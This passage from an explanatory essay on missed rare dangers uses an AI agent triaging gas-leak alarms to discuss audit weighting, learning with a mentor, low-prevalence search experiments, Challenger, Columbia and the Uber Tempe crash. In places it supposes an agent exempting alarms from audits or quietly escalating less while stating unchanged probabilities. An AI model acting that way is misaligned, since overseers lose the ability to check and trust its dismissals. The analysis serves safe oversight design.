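| Dismissed alarms | Number | Audit probability | Leaks found | Estimated misses |
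|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pressure drop | 20,000 | 50% | 30 | 30 / 0.5 = 60 |
| All others | 980,000 | 5% | 2 | 2 / 0.05 = 40 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 32 | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 100 misses per million dismissed alarms. The auditors found 32 leaks in 59,000 checks, so without the weights they would have put the rate at 542 per million. That is more than five times the weighted estimate, because they checked a larger share of alarms where leaks were most common.

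Weighting removes this bias. If a missed leak has probability q of being audited, it counts as 1/q leaks when it is audited, so on average it counts as one. Raman and colleagues use the same weighting in a learning algorithm that always keeps some chance of escalating and divides each observed loss by the probability of having escalated. The estimate is unbiased only if every dismissed alarm has some chance of being audited, the company records that chance, and the auditors recognise the leaks they see. If the agent can exempt "obvious noise" from audits, weighting cannot account for any leaks among those alarms.

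An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. In the table, one more leak among the ordinary alarms would have added 20 to the total. A single plant that dismissed all its alarms and audited 1% of them would check one a day. If 1 alarm in 10,000 were real, these audits would find a leak about once every 27 years. Random audits can expose a kind of alarm that the agent often gets wrong, but they can't show within a reasonable time that at most 4 in a million of its dismissals are wrong.

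Auditors can make better use of their time by checking the cases the agent is least certain about. One of the methods in *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* uses confidence bounds to decide when information is worth acquiring. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that, when labels fit some rule exactly, a deterministic learner can succeed at any task of this type that a randomised learner can. But a fixed audit schedule gives some alarms no chance of an audit, so it cannot supply the weighted estimate.

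### New kinds of alarm, new conditions and wrong labels

The rule of three assumes that every alarm has the same chance of being real. An agent makes a pooling error when it applies a base rate learned over all alarms to a kind it has rarely seen. Suppose 1,000 alarms went off while contractors were on site, and all were false. In 990 cases, welding fumes set off the sensor. In the other 10, the contractors were digging beside the gas line, which can disturb a sensor but can also break the pipe. The pooled record gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the chance that an alarm is real. The 10 digging alarms alone give a bound of about 26%. If 1 digging alarm in 100 were real, there would still be a 90% chance that all 10 would be false.

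An agent that treated every alarm as unique would avoid this error but learn nothing from experience. To group alarms sensibly, an agent needs to know something about causes, such as that digging can break a pipe. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives a medical example of a similar failure, in which neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

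A change in conditions also limits how much of the record still applies. If a plant makes a change like the device upgrade at the DuPont plant every 100 days, the relevant record never exceeds 10,000 alarms. The upper bound then never falls below 300 in a million, which is 75 times the threshold of 4 in a million. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, studied learners whose target changes gradually, and judged algorithms by how much movement they could tolerate. The faster the target moves, the harder it is to keep a good approximation of it. A plant with this threshold therefore cannot justify dismissing lone alarms by counting past ones, and needs evidence about the particular alarm, such as a second detector that stayed silent.

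Operators also make mistakes. Suppose they fail to recognise a share m of real leaks and report them as false alarms. The upper bound then rises from 3/n to

3 / [n × (1 − m)].

If operators miss half of all leaks, 1,000 reports of "false" give a bound of 0.6%. If they close every case without looking, m is 1 and the reports provide no evidence, however many there are. If operators instead wrongly confirmed 1 false alarm in 1,000, the record would contain about ten mistaken confirmations for every real leak.

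Raman and colleagues extend their theory to noisy labels, but their guarantee compares the learner with the best available rule as judged by those labels. An agent could meet this guarantee by agreeing with an operator who is consistently wrong. Audits have the same weakness if the operator who closed the cases also checks them, so the plant needs an independent check, such as a maintenance inspection.

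### Asking a mentor

Trial and error is a poor way to learn which alarms are dangerous if one mistake can destroy the plant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor instead. In each case the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor and takes the action the mentor would take. It never observes how risky an action was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

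Let μₜ be the probability that the action in case t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of getting through T cases safely is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

An agent that is 99.99% safe in each case has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 cases and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 100,000. In most of learning theory, it is enough for the average loss per case to shrink towards zero, but here the total risk has to shrink. The researchers define regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of cases, T, grows.

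The agent also needs some way to apply an answer to cases it has not asked about. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that an answer for one case is nearly as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in case x, then for some constant G and any other case x′,

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ G × distance(x, x′).

This assumption is not enough. The paper proves that if the share of questions approaches zero, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections and chooses the safe action in each one independently, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others. This is an extreme form of the problem behind pooling error.

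Suppose a million cases are spread over 10,000 sections, G equals 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Local generalization keeps the average risk from each wrong guess down to 1 in 40,000, but over all the wrong guesses the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class contains every rule of the form "escalate if the gas reading is above some cut-off". If the mentor escalates at one reading, the agent can infer that it would escalate at every higher reading, not just nearby ones. Formally, the class needs a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases to which its policies can assign every combination of two actions. The cases must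 also not cluster too tightly around a few points. If an adversary can choose each case exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback.

The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed with the answer. Before every action, it also checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a sufficiently similar case, and asks if not. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the damage from each one.

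Both regret and the share of cases in which the agent asks a question then approach zero, but that share can fall extremely slowly. If k numbers describe each case, it shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4k+2)), where T is the number of cases. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent with one number per case would ask in about 10% of a million cases. With ten numbers, it would ask in about 72%, and halving that share would take more than four trillion times as many cases.

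### When the mentor says "ignore it"

The theorem guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Suppose the operator answers "ignore it" to every lone gas alarm, and every missed leak is a catastrophe. The operator's policy has a 37% chance of handling 10,000 alarms without a catastrophe. An agent that copies it has the same chance, so its regret is zero. This policy is also very easy to learn, so the agent would soon ask few questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is trivial when the mentor is bound to fail eventually. They argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

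A careful operator can also violate the assumptions, for example by saying "ignore it" after seeing welders through the window. If the agent's data do not include the welding, alarms with and without welders nearby look identical to the agent. The distance between them is zero, so local generalization would require the same answer to be equally good for both. In the model, the mentor's policy is also fixed, whereas a real operator may investigate alarms in the morning and dismiss them at the end of a shift.

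The group's later work removes other restrictions but still measures the agent against its mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster, in a world where some actions permanently rule out better outcomes. The paper compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and runs separately, so the agent gets no credit for coping well after ruining its own situation. The agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The paper also discusses an earlier result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually outperform a mediocre mentor, but the mentor must still take only safe actions.

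The new bounds are better, but they still allow the share of cases in which the agent asks a question to fall very slowly. If ten numbers describe each case, halving that share would take about four million times as many cases. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In one experiment from the same research programme, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then tested ways for the agent to detect the change and ask for help. The more sophisticated detection methods did no better than asking at random.

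Plaut also writes that this framework "falls apart if no mentor is available". Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore study an agent that has no mentor but can abstain. Abstaining always gives zero reward, while acting may bring a small gain or an unlimited loss. They prove that an agent that always acts in its first case, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. If every case is very unfamiliar, no agent can learn safely, and the best policy is to abstain every time. Between these extremes, their algorithm acts only in cases similar to ones where it is known to perform well, and it acts in less similar cases if it has more cases to learn from.

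Alarm triage differs from this model in two ways. First, the safe fallback for a gas alarm is to escalate or close a valve, because doing nothing amounts to dismissing the alarm. Second, the feedback is reversed. Liaw and Plaut's agent learns nothing when it abstains, because it doesn't see what would have happened, while the gas agent learns from the alarms it escalates if the operator checks them.

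## Experiments with people who look for rare targets

People who watch for danger also see long runs of harmless cases, and psychologists have measured how this changes their decisions. In a typical experiment, a volunteer looks at hundreds of images and says whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. The share of images that contain a target is the target's prevalence, or base rate. When prevalence falls, people miss a larger share of the targets that appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

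### Volunteers, airport screeners and radiologists

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in a simulated baggage screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Training does not remove the effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport security officers examined five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers were better at finding weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

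Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at a breast screening service. Over nine months they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read only those 100 cases, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to a summary in the trade press, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The difficulty of the images cannot explain that gap, but the two settings may also have differed in ways other than prevalence, such as time pressure.

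Targets that appear in far fewer than 1% of images are hard to study in a laboratory, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of them. A smartphone game called Airport Scanner supplied millions of searches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may account for part of the difference. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, the study behind these figures, notes that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show architectural distortion, one sign of it. A radiologist used to the overall rate may still be unprepared for the rarest signs, just as a gas agent may know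 the overall rate of leaks but have seen very few alarms during digging.

### A higher threshold, with the same sensitivity

People might miss rare targets because their sensitivity falls or because their threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, rises. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined the published experiments to see whether sensitivity or the criterion changes. They compared low prevalence (1 to 30%) with medium prevalence (40 to 60%), using 62 effects from 29 publications.

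The threshold was much higher when targets were rare. The average difference was −1.80 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The sign is negative because the researchers subtracted the low-prevalence threshold from the medium-prevalence one. They expect a new study to find an effect between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction should hold even though the size varies widely. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). Shifts in the threshold were larger when the gap in prevalence was larger. The researchers found no reliable differences between novices and professionals or between types of image.

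The figure of −1.80 may be too large. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals publish striking results but not weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are the more likely cause, and they doubt unpublished results could reverse the finding. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the original publications did not report enough data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, so the analysis offers little guidance on events as rare as one in 10,000.

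Raising the threshold for rare targets can be the right choice. Suppose a searcher's evidence follows one bell curve for images with a target and another of equal width for images without one, and the searcher misclassifies 7% of each kind when half the images contain a target. If the only goal is to be right as often as possible, the searcher should raise the threshold at 1% prevalence, and would then miss about 53% of targets. The volunteers in the 2005 experiment missed fewer than that. But if a miss at 1% prevalence is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is the original one, and the searcher should still miss only 7% of targets.

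People also change how long they search when targets are rare. Researchers distinguish the threshold for identifying an object as a target from the quitting threshold, at which a person gives up and reports that nothing is there. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies which found that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to reach the target, and are less likely to recognise it when they look straight at it. An agent that stops opening the second detector's log because it never finds anything there has, in effect, lowered its quitting threshold.

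### Why feedback makes the shift larger

The gas agent gets feedback from the operator on each alarm it escalates. The closest laboratory condition is trial-by-trial feedback, in which people learn after every image whether they were right. In the meta-analysis, the threshold shifted 0.97 standard deviations more in experiments with such feedback than in those with none (b = −0.969, confidence interval from −1.86 to −0.08). That difference is more than half the size of the average effect.

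When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that an image was harmless. Caruso and colleagues suggest that the repetition strengthens people's expectation that the next image will be harmless. People without feedback have to judge how common targets are from their own answers, and may suspect that they are overlooking some. Summaries after each block of images did not detectably affect the shift, but all of that evidence comes from one publication.

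The meta-analysis provides moderate evidence on trial-by-trial feedback. The researchers ran 24 tests of what might alter the effects, and two reached statistical significance, when about one would be expected to by chance. Experiments with and without feedback may also have differed in other ways. However, several studies that directly varied feedback support the same conclusion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for road hazards, matched unfamiliar faces or identified cancerous blood cells, and raised their thresholds at low prevalence only when they received feedback. The blood-cell study found this in both novices and experts.

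Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rarer, people began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. In later experiments on similar tasks, feedback reversed the shift, so that people became more reluctant to report the rare category.

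The reversal is less reliable when people search for an object in a cluttered image. In the road-hazard and blood-cell experiments, withholding feedback removed the low-prevalence effect but didn't produce a clear shift in the opposite direction. In other searches, such as finding a T among Ls, people miss rare targets even without feedback. Withholding benign feedback would therefore be an unreliable remedy, and it would also deprive the searcher of accurate information about the base rate.

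### Bursts, false feedback and rewards

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. Researchers have tried making people wait before answering, showing each image in two halves, filming the searchers and using eye trackers to point out places they had not yet looked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) also reports that one team eliminated the effect by letting people correct their last answer, but others could not replicate this.

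Bursts of common targets have worked better. In a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched 1,000 simulated bags at 2% prevalence without feedback, interspersed with ten blocks of 40 bags at 50% prevalence with feedback. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts lowered their threshold for reporting a target without improving their sensitivity. Later studies of airport screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells found gains in sensitivity as well. The benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen images.

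False feedback also lowers people's threshold for reporting a target. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. After each block, the researchers told one group that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real performance. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group with no feedback, but its sensitivity (the ability to tell mammograms with cancer from those without) did not differ reliably. When the researchers told people they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose.

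Rewards can make a miss matter more to the searcher without any deception. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for three possible targets that appeared at different rates. When the rarer targets earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still influenced the searchers more than reward did. Earlier studies of whether rewards help had conflicting results. Kunar and colleagues also found that people missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the search, and that signing a pledge to do their best helped in a letter search but not with mammograms.

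### Probe trials

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered probes, which are extra images with known targets, through a search instead of grouping them in a burst. After each probe, the screen showed where the target was. In the first of four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 probes raised the share of ordinary targets that the students found, and so did a single burst of 50 extra images. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The probes raised the overall share of images with a target to 25%, so the students were no longer searching for something very rare.

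The second experiment, with 160 people, tested whether the benefit would spread to a different target. People looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the probes showed each letter. The gain in the table is how much detection of ordinary targets improved, in standard deviations.

| Share of probes that showed the letter | Gain in detection |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not reliably different from zero) |
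| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

People who saw only T probes became better at finding Ts but not Os. This fits an older result that Chen and Howe describe, in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help them find a rare gun.

In the third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 people. One letter appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. People looked first at objects that resembled the letter they had seen more often in probes, but they did not inspect more objects before giving up. They never looked at the target in 12.5% of the images that contained one, down from 17.8%. People had learned from the probes where to look, which explains why the benefit did not spread to targets of another shape.

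In the fourth experiment, only some of the 81 participants got feedback on the probes. Probes improved detection of the more frequent letter even without feedback, probably because people noticed that it appeared more often. Only the group with feedback also improved on the less frequent letter. Becker and colleagues therefore recommend telling people when they have missed a probe.

The letters had almost no features in common, so this was a severe test of whether the benefit would spread. Probes that showed many kinds of weapon might help people find weapons in general, but the researchers did not test that. If the benefit does not spread, events planted to keep a watcher alert may improve detection only of dangers that somebody has already imagined.

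### Planted threats in airports and breast screening

Airports already use a version of probes called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial. Many countries require the system, and supervisors use it to train screeners and monitor each person's performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

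Donnelly and colleagues cite one study of working screeners in which 4% of images contained an artificial threat, far below the rate in the probe experiments but well above the rate of real threats. Becker and colleagues report that threat detection rose in airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check how much it improves the detection of real weapons or which settings work best.

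Planted cases also take up time that a reviewer could spend on real ones. Chen and Howe compared two uses of the same effort in a laboratory version of breast screening. In the double-reading protocol, which a major Australian screening service uses, two people read every image and a third resolves disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on catch trials, which were extra images that always contained a target. Both protocols had real targets in 4% of images, and the catch trials raised the overall share to 44% in the single-reader protocol. The researchers told participants about the catch trials in advance, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists.

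In the first experiment, which used letters, people with catch trials averaged 22.8 seconds on an image before reporting it clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Their threshold for reporting a target fell, but the evidence that their sensitivity had improved was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that imitated tumours. Catch trials increased both correct detections and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as under double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to proceed to a clinical trial but advised against one. Each experiment had only 14 volunteers as first readers, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The comparison was also demanding, because the catch trials had to make up for the loss of a second reader.

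### Which causes could also affect software

Some of the low-prevalence effect may come from boredom. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a T that was present in either 10% or 50% of searches. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect in most of the team's statistical models. The researchers concluded that prevalence probably also affects misses directly, because the best models differed only slightly and two decades of earlier work suggests a direct effect. The researchers gave no feedback on accuracy, so boredom may not explain the additional shift that feedback produces.

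A program does not get bored or press "absent" too soon out of habit, so any rare targets that people miss for these reasons are not evidence that an agent will miss them too. An agent could still develop the shift in threshold, without any lapse of attention, if developers train it to be right as often as possible. It could also quit searching early if they penalise it for time or computation. Researchers can use the experiments on people to decide what to test in an agent, but not to predict how far its threshold will move.

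Testing people on common targets is much quicker than testing them on rare ones, since measuring one person at the rate of cancer in screening would take several thousand images. But someone who finds common targets well may still miss rare ones. Peltier and Becker measured 141 students on the same search at 10% and 50% prevalence. The two scores had a correlation of 0.67, so the scores at 50% prevalence accounted for less than half of the variation at 10%. An agent that does well on common targets could have the same weakness.

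### Learning the odds by repetition

A person can see every outcome clearly and still give a rare one too little weight. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered people pairs of gambles. In one pair, people chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average, and it resembles an escalation, which means accepting a small loss each time to avoid a rare disaster. Among people who read a description of the odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons and watching the outcomes, as often as they liked, before making one real choice, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

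People who learn the odds from experience tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, while people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

Small samples explain much of it. The typical participant pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. Seven draws from the risky gamble have a 48% chance of never producing the large loss. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *Decisions from experience = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the participants weighed what they had seen in the usual way, but that many of them had not seen the rare outcome often enough.

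Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) tested this with larger samples in *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*. Participants drew 40 times from each gamble, and the outcomes they saw matched the true odds. The gap became smaller but did not disappear. In *A meta-analytic review of two modes of learning and the description-experience gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analyzed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained when sampling error was almost absent. Possible explanations for the rest include giving more weight to recent outcomes and treating learned probabilities differently from stated ones.

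Sampling error can mislead an agent in the same way, as when the gas agent's first 1,000 alarms all turn out to be false. A complete log of past alarms does not help an agent that sees only the most recent ones. Stating the base rate in the agent's instructions would give it the information missing from its sample. However, researchers who have given language models the same kinds of choice find that the models can still decide differently when they are told a probability than when they see a run of outcomes.

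## Accident investigations and the normalization of deviance

Most of the people in these experiments had little to lose and only seconds to decide. Accident investigators study professionals who had months or years to examine a warning and knew that lives depended on it. Some of these professionals still came to accept the warning as harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

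### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after an early flight engineers found that it had eroded one. Vaughan told the documentary producer Retro Report that the engineers ran tests, believed they understood the cause and kept flying. The next launch went well, but the erosion came back a few launches later. Each joint had a second ring, which held every time, so NASA waived its requirements for the rings and allowed flights with minor erosion.

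In Vaughan's account, this became a cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, engineers formally acknowledged it and reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the last review had accepted instead of with the original design. If every review accepts damage up to 20% worse than the worst already on record, ten reviews can raise the accepted level about sixfold without anyone approving a large increase.

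The safe flights were also weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times before the accident without losing a crew. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that record excludes only a risk above about 12% per flight. NASA also claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong with the joint.

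Vaughan rejected a common explanation of the launch, that managers knowingly overrode their engineers to keep to a schedule. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, Vaughan found that no one broke the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineering analysis and later successful missions "convinced them" that it was safe to fly.

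Engineers had studied the erosion repeatedly, so simple inattention does not explain the decision either. Before the last launch, some of them warned about the cold weather. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they did not have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. By then, the burden of proof was on those who wanted to stop. An agent that handles alarms could fail in the same way even if it opened every log, followed every rule and wrote a careful reason for each dismissal.

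### Foam strikes on Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in *History As Cause* (2003), a chapter of its report, that foam may have come off on every mission. It had come off the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

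The board concluded that NASA had tolerated the problem "without sufficient engineering justification". NASA still did not fully understand why the foam came off, according to the findings compiled in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. The striking parallel with Challenger is not an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that draws it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

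### Near misses that feel like successes

Hot gas really had reached the eroded rings, and foam really had hit the shuttle, so neither was a false alarm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) studied how people judge a near miss, an event in which chance helps to avert a failure.

Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager received similar ratings after a near miss and a success, but significantly different ones after a failure. *Management Insights* (2008), the journal's summary of the work, reports that participants thought the manager more deserving of promotion after a near miss than when the same decisions ended in failure. In a second set of studies, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than people who did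 not, because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

A near miss can be a reason to feel less safe. Suppose engineers expect foam to hit a vital part on 1 flight in 100, and expect 1 such hit in 10 to be fatal. The estimated risk is then 1 in 1,000 per flight. They hold the first estimate loosely, giving it only as much weight as 0.1 hits in 10 flights, and give the second as much weight as 10 observed hits, 1 of them fatal. Over the next ten flights, foam hits once and does no serious harm. The estimated share of hits that are fatal falls from 10% to 9%, but the estimated frequency of hits rises from 1% to 5.5%. The estimated risk per flight is now about 1 in 200, five times the original figure.

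If the engineers had already known how often foam hit the shuttle, a harmless hit would have been a good reason to feel somewhat safer. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating could explain their results, and concluded that people's sense of danger fell even though they did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. An agent that behaved similarly would escalate less often while still stating the same probability of a leak, so checking its stated probabilities would not reveal the change.

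The description of a near miss also affects how people respond to it. In studies of hurricane preparation, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found that people who heard about earlier near misses could mistake luck for resilience (*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, 2011). Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but less when they saw it as one that almost happened (*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, 2012).

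At the gas plant, an operator might also label a lucky escape "harmless", such as a real leak where the wind blew the gas away from a flame. An agent that counts it as a false alarm will underestimate how often leaks happen.

### One second of suppressed braking in Tempe

Engineers can also build distrust of alarms into a system before it has any experience. In 2018, Uber was testing self-driving software on public roads in Tempe, Arizona, using a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. On the night of March 18, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's logs to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

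| Seconds before impact | The software's classification of Herzberg | Its prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plans to steer around it |
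| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; starts a one-second delay before any emergency response |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB calls the one-second delay "action suppression". It began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The software did not brake or alert the operator during the delay.

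After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. By the time the delay ended in Tempe, the software could not prevent the crash within its braking limits, so it sounded the alert and planned to slow down gradually.

A check before acting can be worthwhile, as it was when the gas agent read a second detector's log for $1. In Tempe, the check took one of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The logged speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately at the software's maximum would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, or to just over 30 mph with the limit on how quickly braking could increase. Removing the delay alone would have sounded the alert one second earlier, but it would not have produced even that much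 braking, because of the rule against braking hard to soften a crash.

The software had already lost more time than that. Whenever it changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movements and treated her as a new object. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. As a result, it detected her for more than four seconds without identifying her as a person walking into the car's path. The gas agent would make a similar mistake if it judged each detector's alarm separately instead of combining them. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and stopped using action suppression. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

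The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should.

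Uber had also removed other safeguards. Less than five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

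The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a response might be reasonable in a system under development, where engineers expect false alarms. It criticised combining that delay with so few other protections. Unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous, because another car may be following closely. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the test car, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms.

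### A missile warning that deserved dismissal

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received satellite warnings of American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

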